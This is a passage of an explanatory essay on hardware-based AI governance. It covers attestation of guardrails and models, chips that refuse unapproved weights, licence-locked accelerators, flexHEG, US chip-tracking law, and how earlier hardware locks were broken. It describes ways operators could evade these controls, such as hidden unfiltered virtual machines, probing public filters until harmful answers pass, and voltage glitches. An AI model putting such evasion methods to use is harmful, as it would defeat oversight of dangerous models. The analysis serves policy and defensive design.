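Someone with readable weights but no suitable computer may rent a GPU. The cloud provider owns the machine, so it could accept only approved engines, check them by attestation, and close the account of anyone who used another. In this case, attestation can restrict the use of even public weights. To avoid this, the customer would have to find a more permissive provider or buy a machine.

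Cloud companies, however, mostly sell confidential computing as a way to hide customers' work from the cloud company itself. The C8s design treats the cloud provider as untrusted and keeps it from reading the memory of customers' virtual machines. A customer could therefore run a restricted model on an unfiltered engine inside a confidential virtual machine, and the provider would find this harder to detect than in an ordinary one. To prevent this, the provider would have to limit confidential virtual machines to software on its own list, which many customers with legitimate secrets would dislike.

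### Proving which filter and which model a service uses

A company that sells access to a chatbot may need to show its customers or a regulator that it filters the answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a way to do this. They put an open-source filter inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the chatbot, and ran the program in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. For a question *x* and an answer *r*, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and *H*(*x*, *r*), a hash of the two together. The customer can check that the wrapper is the published one and that the report belongs to this answer, without the company having to reveal its instructions to the chatbot.

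The researchers tried to cheat by altering the filter's code, the report or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE made the filters and the chatbot 25% to 38% slower, and producing a report added a tenth of a second. The TEE also needed a larger server, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

A valid attestation report shows that the filter ran, not that the answer is safe. One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged as unsafe were safe. Because the filter is public, a dishonest company could also keep testing outputs against it until harmful answers got through. They therefore say nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety.

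In their trial, the chatbot's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the report covered the program that called them but not the models. PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, can cover the model too when it runs on the company's own protected hardware. For each answer, PAL\*M signs hashes of the question, the model, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and the answer, and adds the GPU's attestation. A regulator that already has the official hash of Llama 3.1 8B can then confirm that this model produced the answer.

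When someone quantises a model, PAL\*M signs the hashes of the original and of the result, together with the method. For fine-tuning, it has to cover the training data too, which is harder because training programs often read records from disk in random order, and the operator could tamper with the disk. PAL\*M hashes each record *d*<sub>*i*</sub> along with its position *i* at the moment the program reads it, and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime *q*:

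∏ *h*(*d*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *i*) mod *q*

The product is the same whichever multiplications are done first, but it changes if someone replaces a record or moves it to another position. A regulator could combine the signed reports to trace an answer back through a fine-tuned model to the original model. This avoids the difficulty of recognising altered copies, at least for companies that want to prove where their model came from.

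Most of the time PAL\*M adds is spent on hashing. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, running a single prompt and producing proof for it took 43 seconds instead of 15, including 27 seconds of hashing. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227. The added time was about the same because PAL\*M hashed the model only once. Fine-tuning took at most about 2% longer.

These reports are useful to a customer who checks the one that comes with each answer, but they don't show a regulator that the company never runs an unfiltered model. As Gloria Z explains, the operator of an attested virtual machine could start a second one without a filter on the same hardware, and the first one's report wouldn't show it. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs concealed 1% of its computing power, it could perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to reach a training limit in one proposed treaty.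 A hundred GPUs could also serve an unfiltered open model to a great many people.

### Who can check the hardware

Gloria Z, who wrote the essay as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the biggest problem with TEEs for AI governance is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. An auditor can read an open-source engine's code, build the program independently, and confirm that its hash matches the one in the attestation report, if the build process gives identical results every time. Nobody outside the manufacturer can do the same with a chip. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, couldn't tell for certain which of the H100's internal processors produces its attestation reports.

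The verifier also has to trust how the manufacturer handles its keys, because anyone who can certify a new attestation key in NVIDIA's name could produce a valid report for any software, even without a GPU. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish open designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z is fairly optimistic that open designs will spread, but the factories and supply chains are still hard to inspect.

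Having to trust the chip manufacturer is a bigger problem for some users of an attestation report than for others. A developer that already trains its models on NVIDIA's chips will probably accept NVIDIA's certificates when it decides whether to release a key. Two rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty have much more reason to object, especially if the manufacturer is based in one of their countries.

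## Accelerators that would refuse unapproved models

Dana could run the readable copy of the model without a filter because her H100 runs whatever she loads into it. Attestation would only have produced a report for somebody else to act on. Several writers have proposed chips with local enforcement, which would refuse to run certain models, or anything at all, without permission.

### Chips that check the model

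*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that GPUs should load a model's tensors only if the model has a safety certificate. The author argues that open-weight models are not far behind the closed models that can already carry out large cyberattacks, but that nobody monitors how people use the open ones. Powerful models all need GPUs, which are scarce and mostly made by NVIDIA, so the author sees GPUs as a natural place for a check. The scheme is based on HTTPS, in which browsers check certificates that authorities such as Let's Encrypt issue to websites.

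The author would put the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs generally need recent versions of CUDA, so a dangerous future model would run efficiently only on machines that had the check. One commenter replied that building the check into the chip would be better, as Apple does to keep unsigned software off its devices.

People could avoid a check in CUDA because they can use NVIDIA GPUs without it. NVK, an open-source driver, supports the Vulkan graphics standard, and llama.cpp can run models through Vulkan, although this may be slower. NVK still relies on firmware that NVIDIA signs, so a check in the firmware would be much harder to avoid.

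Another proposal, Verified Open Weights, has almost the opposite aim. The chip would hash a model's weights and run the model only if somebody had published them. Anyone who trained the model further would have to publish the changes and get approval from several parties, perhaps three. This would make it harder to train a powerful model in secret.

The check would do very little to restrict released weights, which would pass because they are public. An "uncensored" Llama on Hugging Face would run. The check would block a hospital's private version, trained on patient records, until the hospital published it, and published weights can leak parts of their training data.

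### One model load, step by step

Suppose Dana buys a future GPU with the certificate check in its driver, and opens Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM. The load might go like this:

1. vLLM reads the weight file and asks the driver to copy the tensors into the GPU's memory.
2. The driver works out whether the data are a model's weights and therefore need a certificate.
3. It finds the certificate and checks that a recognised authority signed it.
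4. It hashes the weights and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
5. If the hashes match, it copies the weights and runs vLLM's calculations. Otherwise it returns an error.

The second step is already difficult because a driver can't reliably tell weights from other programs' data. If the driver required a certificate for all data, it would block ordinary software. If it required one only for data labelled as weights, Dana could leave off the label.

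There is also a gap between the fourth and fifth steps, because vLLM could show the driver a certified file and then copy different numbers into memory. To prevent this, the driver would have to load the weights itself and stop other programs from changing them. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it would need an exception, which Dana could try to use to load a forbidden model.

The LessWrong post leaves open who would sign the certificates. Meta could sign for Llama, but it would be vouching for its own product. A government agency or a standards body would be more independent. Web browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and one careless authority can undermine the system. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google's websites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. A single authority for AI models would avoid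 that weakness, but it would have a veto over every model.

It is also unclear what the certificate would show. An ordinary HTTPS certificate shows that the applicant controls a web address, which a computer can check in seconds. The author acknowledges that nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe. Governments would also disagree about the standard. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, for example, require them to uphold "core socialist values".

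The author suggests instead certifying that a model is the original published version. Llama 3.1 8B would pass if Meta had signed it, and a copy with its safeguards trained away would fail. A computer can at least check this, but the approach relies on the original developer having made the model safe, since a developer could also sign a model it released with no safeguards.

Under this rule, Dana couldn't run any fine-tuned model, however harmless. The proposal would therefore apply the rule only to very powerful models, such as those that reach ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic adds stronger safeguards to its own models. That would spare most hobbyists. However, a GPU can't measure how capable a model is, so somebody would have to list the dangerous ones. The allowlist would then become a blocklist, with unlisted models allowed to run, and the driver would have to recognise altered copies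 of the listed models.

### Chips that check a licence

Other designs avoid the problem of identifying the model. The chip needs a valid licence to work, whatever it is running.

James Petrie, a researcher who works on hardware for AI governance, has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip. As Ansari describes the design, each block controls a piece of logic the chip needs and holds an allowance that falls as the chip is used. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number and a licensing authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the silicon. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip starts producing errors.

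Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. With so many blocks, disabling one isn't enough to unlock the chip. But the blocks are spread over the chip's whole surface, and no single enclosure protects them. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few. A block also needs defences against attackers who measure its power use to find secrets, or briefly change its voltage to make a check malfunction.

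*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes an offline licence as a signed authorisation, with a computing budget and an expiry date, that the chip checks without a network connection. Gomes points out that someone could deliver renewals by hand to military or industrial systems that never go online. In a version from the research institute RAND, which Ansari also describes, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel has sold something similar, Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features of processors they already had.

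A limit of 1% would ruin a large training run but might barely affect someone running a small model. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at 1% it could still do 10<sup>13</sup>. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per token, so the chip could do the arithmetic for about 600 tokens a second. If the limit also applied to how fast the GPU reads its memory, the 16-gigabyte version of the model would produce about two tokens a second, and the 4.5-gigabyte version about seven, which is roughly as fast as people read.

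A computing budget has the same weakness. Generating a thousand 500-token answers takes about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or eight seconds of an H100's peak output. Training the same model took roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A budget could easily prevent training without blocking those answers, but one small enough to block them would make the GPU useless for almost everything else.

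### Chips with rules that can change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would allow more detailed rules than a simple licence. FlexHEG has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors how people use the accelerator and checks that they follow the rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a series of reports on the idea, including Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

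How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the developer is claiming. If the developer wants to prove what it did in the past, tampering only has to leave visible traces. If it promises not to do something in the future, the enclosure must also destroy the accelerator's ability to work before an attacker can remove the rules or extract the secret keys. Otherwise the developer could later open the enclosure and do what it promised not to do.

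For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the data going to and from the accelerator, so it could check the rules without relying on what the accelerator reports. One option is to modify the network card that connects the accelerator to others, which a third party might be able to do without waiting for NVIDIA to redesign its chips. They also consider a firmware update that would make existing accelerators require periodic authorisation. This would be quicker, but someone who has the chip could change its firmware and use a precisely timed voltage glitch to bypass the signature check.

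In principle, the guarantee processor could enforce an allowlist by hashing the weights that pass through it. This would raise the same questions as the certificate scheme, and the processor may not receive all the data it needs. A network card is a good place to monitor a training run in which thousands of accelerators exchange data, but Llama 3.1 8B fits on one accelerator and can run without exchanging data with others.

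FlexHEG is mainly meant to let frontier developers prove to rivals or foreign governments that they are keeping an agreement, without revealing how they train their models. For example, a developer could use a group of chips to show that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing. Such a developer has a reason to accept the hardware because it wants others to believe the guarantee, but Dana has no such reason.

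Gomes proposes three rules as a starting point for hardware that has flexHEG or a TEE:

- Every training run above a certain size must produce a signed record of the computing used and the hardware involved.
- The most capable models must be tied to particular attested installations, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
- The hardware must report its compliance at regular intervals. If it misses a report, its abilities are limited, but it doesn't shut down immediately.

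He says that these rules don't restrict what people may build, train or deploy. They would create a record of large training runs but do little about released weights. As he points out, removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so it would fall far below any threshold for the first rule. The second rule could work for encrypted weights but not for readable ones.

### How close the technology is

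In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The table gives the ratings most relevant to refusing unapproved models.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype; existing counters are for debugging and don't resist tampering |
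| Attesting what a chip is running | Requires R&D | Attackers can learn secrets from power use and timing; poor support for many GPUs |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Strong physical protection could take several years |
| Licences checked by a security processor | Near-term with existing attestation; requires R&D against strong attackers | The H100 has some of the parts, but they don't protect it from physical attack |
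| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | Chips take years to design and manufacture |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Many countries would reject another state's power to disable their chips |
| Approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no plan for lost keys or an unresponsive party |

One reason is already out of date. In Asad and Grunseid's benchmark, protected models ran on eight GPUs with little loss of speed, though that is far fewer GPUs than a cluster of thousands.

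None of the 20 mechanisms is a chip that refuses particular models. Most of the ideas concern training, and Ansari notes that nobody has produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. The certificate scheme would therefore need both the unfinished technology in the table and a way to recognise models.

Ansari argues that these chips needn't be impossible to break. Companies that want to avoid a fee will mostly look for flaws in software, while well-funded criminals might attack the chip's power supply. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. For most attackers, breaking the protection only has to cost more than following the rules. If a state breaks it, the tampering has to leave evidence that an inspector could find.

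This is a good argument for controlling large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It is much weaker for restricting released weights, because one unlocked accelerator can run a small model for many people. Still, few hobbyists could attack a chip's circuits themselves, so a well-made lock would stop far more people than a check in llama.cpp.

### Who would control the chips

The best argument for putting the restriction in chips is that so few companies can make them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies making the most advanced processors. By regulating a few designers and manufacturers, a government could get the restriction into most new accelerators, but it has little hope of finding every fork of an inference engine. Ansari warns that this opportunity may not last, since China is spending heavily on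 its own chip industry and the hardware needed for the restriction will take years to develop.

Gomes also presents hardware controls as a way to keep open models available. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs available. Countries without the computing power to train models can download open ones and adapt them. If developers stop releasing weights because they fear misuse, those countries will depend more on foreign AI services. Governed chips might let developers keep releasing weights, but only if people couldn't run the models on other chips.

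These controls would give whoever runs them power over what other people may compute. Updatable rules are useful when a new danger appears, but they could also stop a chip's owner from using a model after they have bought the chip. NVIDIA publishes its own Nemotron models, so it would be judging its competitors if it ran the approval scheme. A government running the scheme could refuse models that produce criticism of it. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such controls, and that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out smaller ones.

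As a partial answer, FlexHEG's designers suggest that the guarantee processor could be open source, so outsiders could inspect it for hidden controls, and that changes to its rules could require several parties' approval. In a treaty, those parties could be the governments that signed it, so none of them could change the rules alone, but the owner of a single GPU would have no vote. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

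A model check would particularly hinder researchers. Those who study AI safety sometimes train models to deceive or to write insecure code, so that they can learn how the behaviour arises and how to remove it. A safety authority would have good reason not to certify those models. It could give researchers special licences, but university laboratories would then have chips that could run any model, and some of those chips or licences would probably reach other people.

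Foreign buyers have already objected to the idea of remote control. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence.

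NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building in a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that attackers could gain control of a secret way to disable chips. Supporters of flexHEG want an open design with public rules, so this objection applies less to their proposal. But even a publicly known off-switch would need a secret signing key, and anyone who stole the key could issue false licences or commands.

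The proposals also give chipmakers little reason to take part. The LessWrong post raises this problem for NVIDIA, which got rich from demand for the models its customers run and would now have to limit them, but offers no solution. Gomes thinks getting chipmakers to cooperate is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. He suggests they might accept one international standard to avoid many national ones, and that governments could let them sell governed chips in more countries.

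Some evidence supports his second suggestion. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells NVIDIA hardware and has customers in Malaysia. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, he said his company would use NVIDIA's tracking tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. Buyers may well accept a model check to get chips they couldn't otherwise have, but someone who can already buy an unrestricted GPU in a shop would gain nothing by accepting one.

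### What Congress and NVIDIA are doing

The hardware measures closest to taking effect address chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and wants to know whether chips it allowed into other countries have stayed there.

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, described a plan to Reuters in which chips would report their location, and chips without a proper export licence would be unable to boot. The boot restriction would have been a form of local enforcement, but the licence would have covered the chip's export, so the owner could have run any model once the chip had started.

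The Chip Security Act, which Foster supports, focuses on the first part. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

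A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic visits to the buyer's site would count, so a chip could meet the requirement without any new technology inside it. Rehman complains that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled visit, and that the deadlines are too long. The quoted requirement is about detecting diversion, so it doesn't oblige a chip to stop working, let alone to inspect a model.

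Industry groups opposed the bill, but NVIDIA had privately told Foster that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November report in *MIT Technology Review*. Ansari likewise rates using software to locate chips by measuring signal delays as "near-term". A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make a distant chip seem close. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

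The act may become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures to the bill, and that China's government objected. Rehman wrote in November that negotiators were discussing the Chip Security Act as part of the package.

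On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three measures needed to join the package. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, so the wording of the tracking requirement could change.

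On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Commerce Department, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the policy as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

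Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from data about the server and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) says NVIDIA gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

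Martin explains that the software can also monitor a GPU's health and use cryptography to verify its integrity. Neither function identifies the model running on the GPU, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention switching off a GPU that fails a check. A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur could pass every audit while its customers ran an "uncensored" Llama on the GPUs.

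## How long hardware restrictions have held against owners

A chip that blocks unapproved models has to keep blocking them even when its owner wants to run one. Nobody sells such a chip, so the best evidence comes from other restrictions that companies have built into hardware. Some lasted a few weeks and others more than ten years.

### NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining

The closest precedent is a limit that NVIDIA put on its GeForce graphics cards in 2021. At the time, people could earn money by using a GPU to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The GPU calculated hashes in search of one that solved a puzzle, and the network paid whoever found it. Miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

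That February, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half. Games would run as before, and miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs.

NVIDIA didn't say which attributes the driver looked for, but Ethereum mining was easy to recognise. Each hash required 64 reads of 128 bytes at unpredictable places in a data set of more than four gigabytes. The RTX 3060's full rate is about 48 million hashes a second (MH/s), according to WhatToMine's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Full Unlock*, so an unrestricted card read nearly 400 gigabytes a second in this pattern. Few other programs do anything similar. Miners couldn't switch to a different calculation, because the rest of the network would have rejected their results.

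An NVIDIA spokesman said that the GeForce RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing". He described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limit. The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that lifted the limit in some configurations. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes the company as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

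NVIDIA then introduced an updated limiter with later RTX 3060 cards. In May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". NVIDIA kept the promise Wuebbling made on its behalf in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* not to slow down cards that people already had. The RTX 3090, the most expensive card in the series, never had the limit.

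Mining software recovered the lost speed in stages. In August 2021 a new version of NBMiner raised the rate from 50% of the maximum to as much as 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Miners could also use the rest of the card's capacity to mine a second currency. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that removed the limit from all the affected models except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, noted that the NiceHash software was an untested pre-release version and worked only on Windows.

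PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a Polish website tested NiceHash's software on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 117 MH/s, up from 85–88 MH/s. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement. Earlier, people looking for an unlock had risked downloading malware that posed as one.

NVIDIA itself removed the limit in October 2022, in driver 522.25, and didn't mention the change in the release notes. Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), the limiter failed to ease the shortage, and card prices fell only because cryptocurrencies crashed and Ethereum mining ended. The limiter may still have deterred some miners in 2021, when it cut their income from each affected card by a third or more.

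### How a signature check differs

NVIDIA controlled the driver, the firmware and the chip, and it had to recognise work far more distinctive than running a language model. Even so, some owners escaped the limit within weeks, and most could do so within fifteen months. This is a bad sign for any gate that would try to detect a forbidden model from a GPU's activity.

The defeat of the mining limiter is weaker evidence against a signature check designed in from the start. The limiter let every program run and slowed down only mining software. A programmer could change that software and see at once from the hash rate whether the change had helped. With a signature check, an almost correct file fails in the same way as a completely wrong one, so nobody can work towards a valid signature by trial and error. Attackers have to find a mistake in the checking code, obtain the signing key, or disturb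 the chip while it does the check.

However, a signature check wouldn't have prevented NVIDIA's own mistake. Driver 470.05 was a genuine NVIDIA driver, so the handshake accepted it. Phone and console makers limit the damage from such mistakes by preventing updated devices from returning to an older version. NVIDIA couldn't do the same with miners, who could keep a useful driver for as long as it ran their software.

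NVIDIA's task was also easier than restricting AI models would be. It only needed to make mining less profitable, and halving a card's speed did that, but someone running a small model at home would barely notice the same slowdown.

### Signed code that lasted

NVIDIA had much more success with signed firmware. From the GeForce GTX 900 series in September 2014, its GPUs required NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that controls clock speed. Volunteers had written an open-source driver, Nouveau, without NVIDIA's help. They couldn't load their own firmware, and NVIDIA didn't give them a signed version that could raise the clock speed. Under Nouveau, the cards therefore stayed near their low startup speed and ran demanding games at a fraction of their normal performance.

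This lasted for more than nine years. In May 2022 NVIDIA published the core of its own Linux driver as open source, along with signed firmware that other drivers could use. Nouveau added support for that firmware in Linux 6.7, in January 2024, and could then run newer cards at full speed. The GTX 900 and 1000 series lack the processor that runs this firmware, so the change did not help their owners. The volunteers had not found a way around the signature and depended on NVIDIA's decision to help them.

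Nouveau's developers were skilled, but few people had a strong reason to attack the firmware, because anyone who wanted full speed could install NVIDIA's free driver. The restriction applied to the firmware, not to what people computed on the GPU, so it shows that NVIDIA can protect a small piece of code but not that it can control which models people run.

Apple's iPhones have faced much more determined attackers. An iPhone starts by running the boot ROM, which is code built permanently into the chip. This code checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the apps. Apple's servers must also approve each installation of the operating system, iOS, and they normally stop approving an old version soon after a new one comes out. People who "jailbreak" a phone (remove these restrictions) often have to avoid updates, because an update may fix the flaw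 they used.

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Apple couldn't fix the flaw in phones it had already sold, but the attack required a cable and its effect ended when the phone restarted. iPhones released since autumn 2018 don't have the flaw, and when iOS 18 came out in September 2024, nobody had published a full jailbreak for iOS 17 on them. Spyware companies break into recent iPhones, but their methods are expensive enough that Apple has offered researchers up to $2 million for comparable ones since November 2025.

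Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and its protection against unsigned code lasted for more than 12 years. In March 2026 security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first successful attack on its boot ROM, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The attack disturbs the chip's power supply. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not the later One S and One X, according to The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026). It also requires modifying the console's circuit board, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as too complicated to repeat on a large scale.

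Tony Chen, one of the engineers who secured the console, said in a 2019 talk that his team had expected owners to attack the hardware and wanted to defeat any attack that cost less than about ten games, or $600. They judged that few people would pay more than that to get games for free. Ansari similarly argues that breaking a governed chip only has to cost more than following the rules. A lock for AI models would have to defeat much more expensive attacks, since a criminal group might pay far more than $600 for a model that could help it attack a bank.

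### What the lasting restrictions have in common

In each of these cases, one company controlled the whole chain of signed code. Apple and Microsoft could also change the hardware in the next model and send frequent updates to devices already in use. They kept their most important secrets inside the chip, where software couldn't read them directly.

Phones and consoles also give their owners a reason to stay connected. An Xbox owner who refuses updates can't play online, and one who modifies the console risks a ban. Since 2016, Microsoft has also given hobbyists a legal way to run their own programs on an ordinary Xbox One, by switching it into developer mode for a small fee. Many people who might have enjoyed breaking the console's restrictions therefore had less reason to try.

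NVIDIA could copy some of this. It designs its chips, signs their firmware and already puts secret keys in them. But someone who runs Llama on a GPU at home needs nothing more from NVIDIA once the driver works, and can leave the computer offline for years. NVIDIA also sells GPUs for running other people's programs. Apple can require a signature on every app because customers accept its App Store, but a GPU that ran only signed programs would be useless to most programmers.

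Even Apple's control over iPhones doesn't extend to model weights. PocketPal, an app in the App Store, uses llama.cpp to run GGUF files that people download from Hugging Face. Apple checks the app's code, but the app opens the weights as data, so the owner of a fully locked iPhone can run a small "uncensored" model without a jailbreak. Apple could stop most iPhone owners by removing such apps from its store, but it would be blocking the apps without identifying the models they run.

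### Freeing one device or every device

A break matters more when owners can use it without each repeating the work. Someone with an original Xbox One still has to take it apart and risk ruining it, even after Gaasedelen's talk, whereas miners only had to install the program NiceHash released.

| Restriction | On sale from | What happened | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce mining limit | February 2021 | NVIDIA's own driver lifted it in March 2021; mining software removed most of it by May 2022 | Anyone with an affected card who installed the software |
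| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Researchers published a boot ROM flaw in April 2018 | Owners of every console made until then |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X | 2011 to 2017 | A researcher published a boot ROM flaw in September 2019 | Owners of every such phone, until it restarted |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | A researcher presented a boot ROM attack in March 2026 | Owners of the original model, one console at a time |
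| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | Someone published boot ROM keys at the end of 2025 | Nobody immediately; later, perhaps owners of every existing console |
| NVIDIA's signed GPU firmware | September 2014 | NVIDIA released firmware that open-source drivers could use in 2022 | Owners of cards from 2018 onwards |

Nintendo had sold almost 18 million Switch consoles by the end of March 2018, a few weeks before researchers published a flaw in the console's NVIDIA Tegra X1 chip. No update could fix those consoles, so Nintendo could only correct the chip in the ones it made afterwards. Sony has a similar problem with the PlayStation 5, whose BootROM keys have leaked. According to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*, the keys don't unlock the console by themselves, but they make it easier to find other flaws, and Sony can't replace them in consoles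 people already own.

When products share a secret key, one discovery can compromise many of them. In March 2025 Google researchers published EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a CPU. AMD had used the same secret key across many chips, and for four generations it was an example key printed in a public US government standard. The researchers could therefore forge updates that the processors accepted as AMD's. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) lists five such hardware flaws from recent years, all in AMD products. Bryant works for Intel, AMD's main competitor, which probably influenced the selection, but the EntrySign flaw was real, and AMD had to issue fixes for processors going back to 2017.

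A licence scheme for accelerators, such as Petrie's, would face the same risk. If someone stole the licensing authority's signing key, the manufacturer couldn't change the matching public key in chips it had already sold.

If each break unlocked only one accelerator, a model check could still stop most owners. A single break could defeat an encrypted release, because one decrypted copy is enough to spread the weights. Copying is less of a problem for game companies, because a copied Xbox game still needs a modified console or an emulator, while decrypted weights will run on an ordinary computer.

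AI is making flaws in this kind of code easier to find. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that its AI tool Security Copilot had helped its researchers find 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders, some of which could have let an attacker get around secure boot. A manufacturer can search its own code in the same way before it makes a chip. After the chip is sold, it can often repair the bootloader but not the boot ROM. Easier bug-finding will therefore probably do more damage to locks already in use than to well-tested new ones.

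### Physical attacks on confidential computing

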